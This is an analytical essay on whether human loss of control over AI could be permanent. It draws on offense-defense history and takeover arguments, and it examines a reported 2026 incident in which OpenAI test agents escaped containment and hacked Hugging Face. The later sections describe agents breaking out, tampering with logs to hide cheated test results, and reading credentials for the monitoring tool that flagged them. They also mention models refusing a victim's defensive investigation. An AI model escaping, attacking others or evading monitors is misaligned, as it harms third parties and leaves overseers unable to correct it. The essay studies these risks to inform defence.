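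Tabarrok's other main evidence is the share of the world's population killed in war each year, which shows almost no trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords to nuclear weapons. He adds that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold with no visible rise in biological attacks. He suggests that the balance is stable because nearly every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance has to explain why it would differ from earlier technologies.

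Tabarrok's *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* argues that the more an attack threatens, the more a defender can afford to spend on stopping it. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than the ships it saved. Similarly, the US Secret Service responded to accurate rifles with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. This is a good account of how the advantage swings back, and it describes what banks do when they have to pay for fraud.

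One reader objected that Tabarrok had assumed his conclusion, that a cheap enough countermeasure exists. Tabarrok granted that defenders can face extra costs but said that forecasts usually exaggerate them. The countermeasure also has to arrive in time, because a navy can't spend its fleet's value on protecting the fleet after losing it. Another reply argues that a balance survives slow changes but breaks when one side improves faster than the other can adapt. It compares this to a method of training AI in which one program makes fake images and another tries to spot them. The two can improve together, but if either gets too far ahead, the training tends to collapse and doesn't recover.

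The war data are weaker evidence than they look. Tabarrok's graph uses a logarithmic scale, on which each step up means ten times as many deaths, so a line that looks fairly level moves between roughly 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year. The records are also incomplete. Peter Brecke, the political scientist who compiled them, thought his catalogue could grow by 20% or more, according to Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023). Where he found no estimate of a conflict's deaths, the website entered 32, the minimum for inclusion.

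The main problem is that deaths don't measure whether attack or defence is easier, and better records wouldn't solve it. In the First World War, trenches gave defenders a strong advantage, but the death rate was among the highest in the series. Several critics suggested that the number of deaths depends more on how many people a country will sacrifice before it gives up.

The cybersecurity evidence has a similar weakness, because people only put valuable things online if they think they can protect them. If attackers had gained a large lead in the 1990s, there might be far fewer online banks today, and losses from cyberattacks might still look small. Critics also thought that cyberattacks and war deaths were too few examples to support such a general claim. Castles favoured defenders until cannons could knock them down, and tanks helped attackers get past trenches.

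An average can also hide a threshold. Genome sequencing has been cheap for only a few years, and a terrorist group is no more likely to use a weapon that costs a hundred times its budget than one that costs a thousand times. Attacks could therefore stay at zero through most of a fall in price and then rise suddenly. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* argues that there is no single balance to measure. In its example, invading half of a mountainous country costs three times as much as defending that half, but invading the whole country costs the same as defending it, because the small population can't guard all the territory. The country could repel many limited invasions and still be an easy target for a total one.

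The most important objection is that a return to balance doesn't help a side that no longer exists. A country could survive nine invasions and permanently lose its independence in the tenth, and its recovery rate would still be 90%. Li cites an argument by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher that when a decision can't be undone, keeping the ability to choose differently later has a value of its own. A permanent loss destroys that ability, and the average of past outcomes doesn't account for this.

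Tabarrok's argument is still a useful reason to expect that most alarming new attacks will turn out to be manageable, as some did in all five contests. It is much less useful for estimating the chance of a rare loss that ends a contest.

### The contests that are missing

People stop calling a contest an arms race once one side has won, so lists of long-running contests leave out those that ended early. The five in the table are listed because they lasted.

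Studying only the contests that are still going can badly distort the record. Imagine 1,000 contests in which every swing has a 10% chance of ending the contest for good. After 20 swings, about 122 are still going. Somebody who studies only those will count 2,440 recoveries and no failures, even though one swing in ten ends a contest. The same bias affects the record of humanity's survival, since nobody would be left to record our extinction.

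Contests that defenders won are also missing, so the selection makes all endings look rarer than they are, rather than simply making the world look safer.

### Encryption, where defenders won

Codemakers and codebreakers were closely matched for centuries. A few hundred years ago, a ruler who hired one expert had a fair chance of reading a rival's letters. In the Second World War, breaking the German Enigma machine took large teams. Today anyone can download free software whose encryption no government is known to be able to break.

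In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that perfectly secure encryption needs a key at least as long as the message. According to Nautilus' *The Cost of Cryptography*, this suggested that encryption would have little use outside espionage. But cryptographers were able to use short keys for long messages by accepting a tiny chance of failure and assuming that no attacker has unlimited computing power.

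Schneier (2026) explains in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that the advantage then went to the defender because each extra bit in a key adds a little work for the person encrypting but doubles the work for someone trying every key. *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities* put the practical limit of such a search at just under 80 bits, when modern ciphers already used at least 128. Those 48 extra bits multiply the attacker's work by 2⁴⁸, about 281 trillion. If computers doubled in speed every two years, attackers would need 96 years to close that gap, and a defender could cancel their progress by moving to a longer key. With AES, the most widely used cipher of this kind, moving from a 128-bit key to a 256-bit one adds only four rounds of scrambling, from 10 to 14.

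Attackers could still find a mathematical shortcut, and AI has made the search for one much easier. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview made the best attack on a 7-round version of AES 200 to 800 times faster. An 800-fold speedup is equivalent to shortening the key by less than 10 bits. The attack also requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which nobody could arrange, and it doesn't work on the full cipher.

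Public-key encryption and digital signatures, which let strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, are less certain. They depend on a handful of mathematical problems that seem hard to solve. The same AI model cut the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK, a proposed signature method, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a 67-million-fold reduction. An earlier candidate, SIKE, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. Neither was protecting anyone's data, because researchers test such methods before adopting them. But a large quantum computer would break most of the public-key methods now in use, and engineers are already replacing them. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that this is a good time to gain a powerful new way of finding weaknesses, unless it undermines all the hard problems at once.

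The defenders' victory looks permanent for well-designed ciphers with shared keys, and is a strong lead elsewhere. Codebreakers met most of the conditions for recovery. They knew they were losing, and intelligence agencies had plenty of money and skilled mathematicians. But the work needed to catch up grew exponentially, so they went around the encryption by stealing keys or breaking into the phones and computers where people read their messages. Schneier thinks the advantage in that wider contest can still change overnight.

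### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a darker example of a contest that ended. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, offered them as precedents for an AI takeover. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and controlled the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later. Francisco Pizarro invaded the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

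Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the place and is divided by infighting. It needs better technology and more cunning than its opponents, but neither advantage has to be overwhelming. He therefore considers a takeover by a small AI system less implausible than people sometimes think, though he notes that he isn't a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI.

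Historians dispute that a few hundred Spaniards defeated the Aztec empire. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo argues that the conquest of Mexico would have been impossible without native allies, above all the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors at the final assault, so Spaniards made up about 1% of his army. The allies also supplied much of the knowledge Cortés lacked. Carballo says in Discover Magazine's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* that native people were coaching Cortés all the time.

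The importance of allies is consistent with Kokotajlo's argument, since he already gives diplomacy much of the credit, but it does change the lesson. The Spaniards won by joining and then dominating a large coalition, which required a deeply divided society. Kokotajlo thinks an AI takeover could look similar, with people who have AI advisers defeating those who don't, and the advisers ending up in charge.

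Disease is the other main objection. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor around 1526 and set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. It reached central Mexico after Cortés had entered the capital but before the final assault. Kokotajlo replies that Albuquerque succeeded without an epidemic, and that an empire 10,000 times stronger than its invaders would still be 1,000 times stronger after losing 90% of its strength. This holds only if the survivors can still act together. An empire that has lost its ruler, its heir and most of its officials may lose far more than 90% of its power to resist. Albuquerque is also a weaker precedent because he captured ports, not the empires behind them.

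The political scientist J. C. Sharman questions how much military technology mattered. In *Myths of military revolution* he argues that Europe's early expeditions overseas mostly lacked the new weapons, tactics and armies that transformed war within Europe. Europeans depended on local allies and often had to defer to stronger states in Asia and Africa. Kokotajlo denies choosing only successes, arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But small European forces had a much more mixed record once Asia and Africa are included.

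The Aztecs recovered once, in the summer of 1520, when they drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, inflicting heavy losses. Cortés retreated to Tlaxcala, his trusted fallback, and returned the following year with a far larger army. In a later rebellion against Pizarro's men, Manco Inca's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the Inca capital. An observer who saw only the Aztec victory of 1520 might have taken it as evidence that the advantage would keep shifting between the two sides.

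Several conditions for recovery failed at once. The Spaniards captured each emperor and gave orders through him, which limited the empire's ability to respond. Disease and war caused enormous losses. The invaders wanted the land and its people's labour but did not need the existing state to survive. Their native allies also did not notice what they were losing. Carballo explains that powerful cities in the region usually taxed the places they defeated and left them to govern themselves, so the allies expected only a change of overlord. Spain imposed direct rule instead. The Tlaxcaltecs kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, but by the time the other allies understood the difference, Tenochtitlan had fallen and they could no longer side with it.

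### What twenty recoveries can show

Suppose historians agreed on 20 comparable swings in the five contests and found that the losing side had recovered every time. Permanent loss could still be fairly common. If each swing had a 14% chance of being permanent, a run of 20 recoveries would happen about 5% of the time, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. For *n* recoveries without a failure, the highest failure rate that the record allows at 95% confidence is:

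1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simpler rule to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. If it hasn't occurred in *n* operations, and *n* is more than 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on its risk is about 3/*n*. By the same rule, it would take about 300 recoveries without a failure to bring the limit on the risk of failure down to 1%.

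The 14% is an upper limit, not a best guess. Someone who started by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would now put the chance of failure in the next swing at 1 in 22, or 4.5%. But even a modest rate adds up over a long contest. At 14% per swing, the chance of at least one permanent loss in the next ten swings is 78%.

These calculations also require independent events with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out. Swings in the same contest are hardly independent, because the same companies often respond with the same tools and money. If each contest counts as one observation, there are 5 recoveries instead of 20, and the upper limit rises to 45%. The probability also isn't constant if attackers improve faster than defenders, or if only the surviving contests were counted.

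Even many past recoveries don't show whether a side would recover from a different kind of shift in advantage. By 1519 the Aztecs had fought neighbours such as Tlaxcala for decades, but they could learn very little from those wars about an enemy who arrived with horses and cannons and was followed a year later by smallpox.

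## Why loss of control over AI is said to be irreversible

People who warn about losing control of AI mostly reason from what a very capable system could do, rather than from past contests. They conclude that people who lost control of such a system could never regain it. Some widely used definitions of loss of control already include irreversibility, so a writer can call it irreversible without arguing for it.

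### Definitions with and without a way back

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by about 100 experts, defined loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), instead describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible". The new definition includes losses that people could reverse at enormous expense, but still excludes any they could reverse cheaply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older wording.

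The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI that covers the most advanced models, defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The loss doesn't have to be irreversible to meet this definition. The definition is almost the same in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the United Nations.

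Suppose a company loses control of an AI agent on Monday and easily switches it off on Tuesday. Under the EU and UN definitions, the company lost control for a day. The 2026 report's stricter definition doesn't count this as a loss of control, because the company recovered easily. Anyone who collects cases under that definition will therefore find no easy recoveries, however common they are.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, noticed that definitions disagree about this and proposed three degrees of loss. They plotted 12 scenarios from earlier writing by how severe and how persistent the harm would be. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. A "strict" loss is permanent, with human extinction as the example. Stix and colleagues left out gradual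 disempowerment because it is so uncertain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* treats permanent loss more broadly, including futures where people survive but remain marginalised indefinitely.

### Sudden takeover

In the best-known argument, one AI system or a group of them takes over quickly:

1. Developers build a system that is better than people at planning, hacking, persuasion and most other useful skills.
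2. The system pursues a goal that conflicts with what people want.
3. People would stop or change the system if they could, so it has a reason to take that ability away from them.
4. It succeeds before anyone stops it.
5. From then on, it can defeat every attempt to regain control.
6. People have therefore lost control permanently.

Step 5 carries the irreversibility. The first four steps could all be true of a takeover that people reverse a year later.

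There are decent reasons to take step 5 seriously. A system that controls computers and factories can use them to extend its lead, which would make its advantage self-reinforcing. Human dictators grow old and depend on soldiers and officials who may one day refuse to obey, but an AI system could copy itself and might not need anyone's obedience.

How long a takeover lasts may also depend on its form. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between AI systems that dominate people, systems that leave people unable to get what they need, and systems that merely play the main part in deciding the future. The second form looks the easiest to reverse, because the survivors could rebuild once the damage stopped, whereas a system that dominated people would keep them from rebuilding.

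Step 5 fails if people keep a way to respond through something the system needs but cannot control. For example, the engineers who run the power stations that supply its data centres might be able to cut off its electricity. A defender of the argument would have to show that the system could replace or coerce those engineers. Its dependence on people today is only weak evidence against the argument, because the system might wait until it can replace or coerce them.

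The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that events would get as far as step 4. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that an organisation won't give a system power over important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a system that seized resources to reach a simple goal would fail long before it was given that power. They also expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI widely, which would leave time to correct mistakes.

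This is a good objection to scenarios in which a laboratory switches on an AI and humans lose control of the world within hours. It is weaker against a system that can tell tests from real use and behaves well only in tests. It also assumes that organisations grant access carefully, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that basic cybersecurity had been lacking when AI agents broke into another company's systems in 2026. People did stop those agents, so the incident is not evidence for step 5.

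### Events that outrun people

A second argument is that even without a hostile system, a malfunction could do irreparable harm before people can respond. AI systems can act within seconds and in many places at once, while people may need hours or months to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out.

Long before AI, defences had periods when no one was on guard. Chin and colleagues describe a guard who passes an entrance every three minutes, which gives an intruder two and a half minutes to force the door unseen. In 2014 the Swiss air force worked only office hours, so Switzerland had to call on France and Italy when an incident happened outside those hours. A defender may also respond quickly enough to stop one attack but not many at once. For example, an air defence that can shoot down any single missile may fail against 1,000.

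Small delays matter much more when a problem grows exponentially. If a faulty AI agent copied itself to new machines and the number of copies doubled every hour, a team that responded after 6 hours would have 64 copies to find. After 12 hours it would have 4,096, and after 24 hours nearly 17 million. Real growth would slow as the agent ran out of suitable computers, which could happen early for a large model because it needs specialised chips.

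The argument that a fast loss of control is irreversible depends on the premise that the AI system destroys something people can't rebuild or replace. Speed isn't enough, since NotPetya did most of its damage to Maersk in seven minutes and the company was working normally again three months later. One way to test the premise is to list what a fast system could reach before anyone responds, then check whether a replacement exists somewhere it couldn't reach. Most computer systems could have such a replacement if somebody paid for it. Human lives can't be replaced, so the speed argument is strongest where an AI system could quickly cause deaths on a huge scale.

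Defenders can also respond faster by letting software decide when to cut off a machine or block a payment. This often works well, but it means people hand over one more decision.

### Dependence that builds up

People might hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make the best-known version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It runs roughly as follows:

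1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more work, including management and government.
2. Firms and states that keep people in these jobs lose out to those that don't.
3. Economies and states have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that need fades.
4. By the time people want to reverse the change, they no longer have the skills, money or political power to do so.
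5. People have therefore lost control for good, although nobody seized it from them.

Chin and colleagues quote a passage in which people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Culture could drift away from human preferences in the same way, for example if AI systems came to produce most of what people read and watch.

In this argument, the irreversible part is step 4, which contains separate claims about skills and power. There is some evidence that skills fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of examinations done without AI some months afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall, and the study didn't test whether the doctors would improve again if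 they stopped using AI. People can usually relearn a skill as long as someone can still teach it.

Lost power is harder to regain. A government that lives on taxes has to keep its taxpayers fairly content. Oil revenue reduces that need, and income from machines could do the same. A firm that goes back to human staff while its rivals don't will have higher costs and may close, so no firm can reverse the change alone. The owners of open mail relays solved a similar problem over several years, but they had kept full control of their own servers. One could test this half of step 4 by watching whether voters, workers and courts can still make firms and governments give up profitable uses of AI.

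The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the danger of an abrupt AI takeover "decisive" and the danger of a slow build-up "accumulative". A slow build-up can still end abruptly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes threats and weaknesses that accumulate until a trigger causes loss of control. For example, a country might run its hospitals and banks on AI for twenty years, let the older methods lapse, and then find during a long outage that nobody knows how to work without it.

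As in the toy model from the opening section, setbacks that come too quickly can add up, even though society may seem to recover from every one but the last. Recognizing a real recovery means checking after each failure whether society can cope with the next one as well as it could before. A bank that gets through an outage by using paper records has recovered, but if it then closes the paper archive to save money, it is more exposed than it was before the outage.

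### When influence runs out

If dependence on AI can remove people's power before any crisis, they should worry about an earlier date than the takeover itself. In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that the date that matters is when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it much. He calls this the point of no return and thinks it might come years before anyone deploys a superhuman system.

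Kokotajlo gives three examples in which no AI system has taken power yet. In the first, a developer still has its superhuman system contained, but nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and rivals will soon release their own. In the second, fairly weak AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI is good only at persuasion, but it has damaged public debate so badly that governments won't take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo compares his idea to the philosopher Toby Ord's remark about climate change, whose effects arrive long after the time to prevent them has passed.

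The developer lacks the time to recover, a problem that looks hard to overcome if rivals really are about to release their systems. In the other two examples, recovery is blocked only if politics stays as it is, and Kokotajlo doesn't show that it would. His conclusion is also milder than the phrase "point of no return" suggests. He speaks of having "significantly less influence" over the future than before, and a group can sometimes regain lost influence.

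In a comment on *The date of AI Takeover*, one reader objected that the point of no return depends on what means people have to respond. The reader gave the example of a falling ball, which gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second. If the only available net can stop the ball at up to 19.6 metres per second, the point of no return comes after two seconds. If the net works at up to twice that speed, it comes after four. The reader also expected people to lose influence over AI gradually, with no single event that anyone could point to afterwards.

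Kokotajlo replied that he had defined the date for a particular group and relative to the influence it has now. He also acknowledged in his post that the loss may be gradual and may have begun years ago. The critic is probably right that there is no single date, but the practical advice still holds, because each means of response can have its own deadline. For example, governments can license the training of powerful models only while training them requires equipment that inspectors can find. People may also gain new means of response as they learn more about how AI systems work.

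Political will rises and falls, so it can return too. Britain left refunds for tricked bank customers to a voluntary code for years before it made them compulsory. Some people worry about a soft point of no return, when governments could still have AI systems switched off but no longer have the will to order it. That point is permanent only if something stops opinion from recovering or having any effect, such as AI companies with so much power over governments and the media that no independent politics is left. Anyone arguing that the point is permanent has to show that degree of capture, and a temporary lack of interest in regulation is poor evidence of it.

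Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" that could come before any point of no return. In this state, AI systems would already have enough access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control if something such as a bad goal or an ordinary malfunction triggered it. Since nobody can rule out every malfunction in advance, society would have to keep preventing disaster for as long as the vulnerability lasted.

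This argument supports the claim that a loss of control is likely, but not that it would be permanent. If the chance of a loss is 1% each year, the chance of at least one over a century is 63%. But if each loss has only a one in ten chance of being permanent, the chance of a permanent loss over that century is just under 10%. The probability that a loss is permanent has to come from one of the other arguments.

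### Control lost and regained

Chin and colleagues focus much more on what people want to do than on what AI can do. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to set and change goals, sense what is happening, decide and act, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The goals of the parts also have to fit the goals of the whole.

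By this definition, people often lose control and regain it. A truck driver skids on a wet road, slows down and still arrives safely. Control also exists at several levels, and losing it at one doesn't always mean losing it at the next. If the truck is wrecked, the delivery company can send another. But if an earthquake stops most of its drivers at once, the company loses control of its deliveries.

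Chin and colleagues accept that a loss of control at a low level sometimes becomes permanent and spreads upwards. A skid, for example, could kill the driver, who can then set no goals at all. Their examples suggest that the outcome depends partly on how much failure the higher levels can absorb. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably have saved the passengers.

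Irreversibility therefore depends on failure spreading from one level to the next, which in turn depends on whether the parts fail separately or together. Take a ship with 16 compartments that floats as long as no more than four flood. If each compartment has a separate 10% chance of flooding, the ship sinks about 1.7% of the time. If a single accident with a 10% chance floods all of them, it sinks 10% of the time, although each compartment is as likely to flood as before. Organisations that all rely on copies of the same AI model are more like the second case. One test is to count how many hospitals or power companies a fault in a single model would stop at once.

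Chin and colleagues argue that AI far below superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) can already cause people to lose some control, even if no AI system gains it. For example, courts could lose the ability to judge cases fairly if people flooded them with fake evidence made by AI. But such losses look like ones people have often reversed, which is a fair reason to doubt that every loss of control is the start of a permanent one.

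Spare capacity is a much weaker answer to step 5 of the takeover argument, because a hostile AI system might work to prevent every repair. A driver can brake again on a wet road, and passengers can escape in lifeboats after their ship hits an iceberg, without the hazard adapting to stop them. When a delivery company fails, a competitor can serve its customers. No competitor could take over from humanity as a whole, so humanity's spare capacity would have to survive within it, beyond the reach of the system that had taken control.

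## Whether the conditions for recovery hold for AI

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found in its models. The incident probably wouldn't count as loss of control under the strictest definition, because people regained control fairly easily. It is therefore a good case for checking which conditions for recovery hold for today's AI systems, and by how small a margin.

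### The July 2026 incident

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test run continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline, adds protections and resumes testing |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
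| 19 July | An alert flags suspicious activity on OpenAI's own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its models were responsible, tells Hugging Face and starts containing them |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its finding |

The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) gives the same dates for the attack and the two disclosures. According to OpenAI, the break-in to Hugging Face's main systems took place on 11 to 13 July, after the agents had spent two days looking for a way in.

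Hugging Face noticed the attack but could not switch off the models behind it, and OpenAI, which could, did not know that they had attacked anyone. Hugging Face's first disclosure attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system but said the model was unknown, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Hugging Face did suspect a leading AI laboratory, Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

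Eleven days passed between the start of the attack and OpenAI's finding. A faster response in the last of those days would not have helped Hugging Face much, because the attack there had ended on 13 July. The agents then spent six days breaking into OpenAI's own network, and this set off the alert of 19 July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, stresses that OpenAI dealt with the problem only after its models had attacked OpenAI itself. If the models had left its network alone, the company might have taken much longer to connect them to the Hugging Face break-in.

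### Noticing the loss

OpenAI's monitoring worked better than its response. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, cites signs in late May and on 27 June, when staff had already traced the strange activity to a test run and decided to let it continue. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not know how much the agents had been communicating with one another.

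The rule banks use to decide when to stop a payment also applies to this decision. Suppose stopping the June test would have cost $100,000 in lost work, while a break-in at another company costs $10 million to investigate and repair. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 1%. Test runs are cheap to stop and restart, so staff should probably stop them on fairly weak suspicion.

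Detection has become faster since then. When another OpenAI model escaped on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. But this speed applies only to incidents the system catches. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that since July the company has admitted to dozens more incidents, many of which it found by looking back. In one, an agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website in June, and the authorities heard about it in September.

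Much more capable systems might be harder to catch. The July agents did little to hide from people. They wrote their plans in plain language, and some discussed whether their actions were allowed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying these records for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised communication and that some tried to tamper with logs. Those agents were trying to make cheated test results look genuine, but an agent could try the same thing to avoid security staff.

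One of the investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one. It wasn't the last, since the September incident came less than a month later. The worry is still reasonable, because a system that understood why the July agents were caught could avoid their mistakes. The best answer is that people can also notice an attack by its effects, as Hugging Face did without seeing any of the agents' reasoning. This works for break-ins, but it would not work well for a slow growth of dependence on AI, because there would be no victim to notice a sudden loss.

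### Keeping the means to respond

OpenAI could end the July attack because the agents ran on its own computers. It stopped the test runs, and later deactivated and encrypted the prototype that had done most of the damage. It also paused training for two weeks from late July. OpenAI announced the pause and the new safeguards on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The pause was partial, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after it ended, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

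These safeguards failed their first public test on 20 September, when a model that was supposed to be offline sent questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a person acknowledged the alert three minutes after it came, but the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

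By November, OpenAI could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that does this. It connects all the jobs that run models on the company's research computers, and if the system fails, model output stops.

This is good evidence about the means to respond, but a fast halt shortens only the last part of the delay. In September, a working halt would have ended the run about 19 minutes after it went wrong, rather than nearly three hours after. The time saved matters because agents act quickly. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions over the five days of the July attack, or about 147 an hour. At that rate, agents would take about 370 actions in two and a half hours and one or two in 35 seconds. But a 35-second halt would have made no difference in June, when staff knew about the activity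 and chose not to stop it.

Constantin reports that the July agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An agent with such credentials might be able to stop the tool from detecting its activity.

A company's halt order also reaches only the computers the company controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, and run it on private machines. Perrigo writes in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) that such models are widely thought to be three to six months behind the closed models that carried out the attack, and that users can sometimes remove their safety features. If an open model of similar ability misbehaved on thousands of private machines, no single organisation could stop it.

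But open models also help defenders. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because of their safety rules, so it switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American company therefore used a Chinese AI to defend itself against an American one. A ban on open models would remove some attackers' tools, but in July it might have left Hugging Face without its best help.

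### Something clean to rebuild from

Computers that an AI agent has broken into can be rebuilt like any others, but the agent itself is harder to fix. OpenAI repaired the compromised service and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found new ways to reach the internet. The repair fixed the flaws that agents had used before, but the prototype had been trained while agents could exploit those flaws, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour.

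A saved copy of a model from before the problem began could serve as a trusted fallback. Developers routinely save such copies, but they need to know how far back to go. The first escape attempt OpenAI describes took place on 8 May, so a copy saved in June might already have had the problem. Malware with a long delay creates the same difficulty for anyone who keeps backups for only 90 days. After the September incident, OpenAI decided not to continue training the model involved and planned a fresh training run, which is safer but wastes more work.

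For more capable systems, even a new training run may be compromised. If an untrustworthy model wrote the training software or chose the examples for its successor, the successor could inherit the problem, much as Thompson's altered compiler passed its hidden password on to every later version. Developers could avoid this by keeping older tools and data that the model never touched, but that gets harder as AI does more of their work.

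*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* suggests fallbacks that don't depend on having a trustworthy AI. Robots could have a check built into their hardware that lets them keep running only if people regularly give cryptographic permission. Power stations could keep a manual shutdown control that no computer can override. These fallbacks are meant to rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system couldn't get around. Modern ciphers are an encouraging precedent, since extra intelligence doesn't make it practical to try every key. But an AI system might persuade or threaten the people who give the permissions and operate the controls. The paper accepts this risk, and aims to leave a hostile system with only such uncertain methods.

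### Surviving until the response works

The July attack did little lasting damage. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. At Hugging Face, the attack exposed some credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. Both companies could keep operating while they investigated.

The loss was small partly because of how the agents behaved. A Hugging Face employee who helped write its report told Forlini that whenever the agents tried a destructive command, they used a setting that only simulates the result. Most of their other actions failed. The agents were looking for answers to a test, and destroying Hugging Face's servers would not have helped. Malware like NotPetya could have done far more expensive damage with the same access, so the small loss is weak evidence about what the next incident would cost.

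With much more capable AI systems, the size of the loss depends mostly on what people connect them to. A system that can only write code for a company can at worst ruin the company and some of its customers. If AI runs a country's power grid or makes its medicines, a failure could kill people before anyone responds. People can limit this in advance by keeping manual controls and by not giving one model access to many essential services. Most countries could afford these precautions today, but they may stop paying for them if nothing goes wrong for ten years, because the spending will look wasteful.

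### Whether AI needs what it attacks

An attacker who needs a system to keep working has a reason not to destroy it. Today's AI agents depend on people for data centres, electricity, chips and repairs. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* treats these dependencies as the main way to stop an AI system that is out of control.

The July agents depended on OpenAI's computers but weren't careful with them. On 4 July, they used one internal service so heavily that it crashed, which cut off a resource they needed and led to the 5 July alert that warned the defenders. Each agent gained from using the service while the harm was spread over all of them, just as spammers share the damage they do to email. The crash is some evidence against expecting AI agents to spare the systems they rely on.

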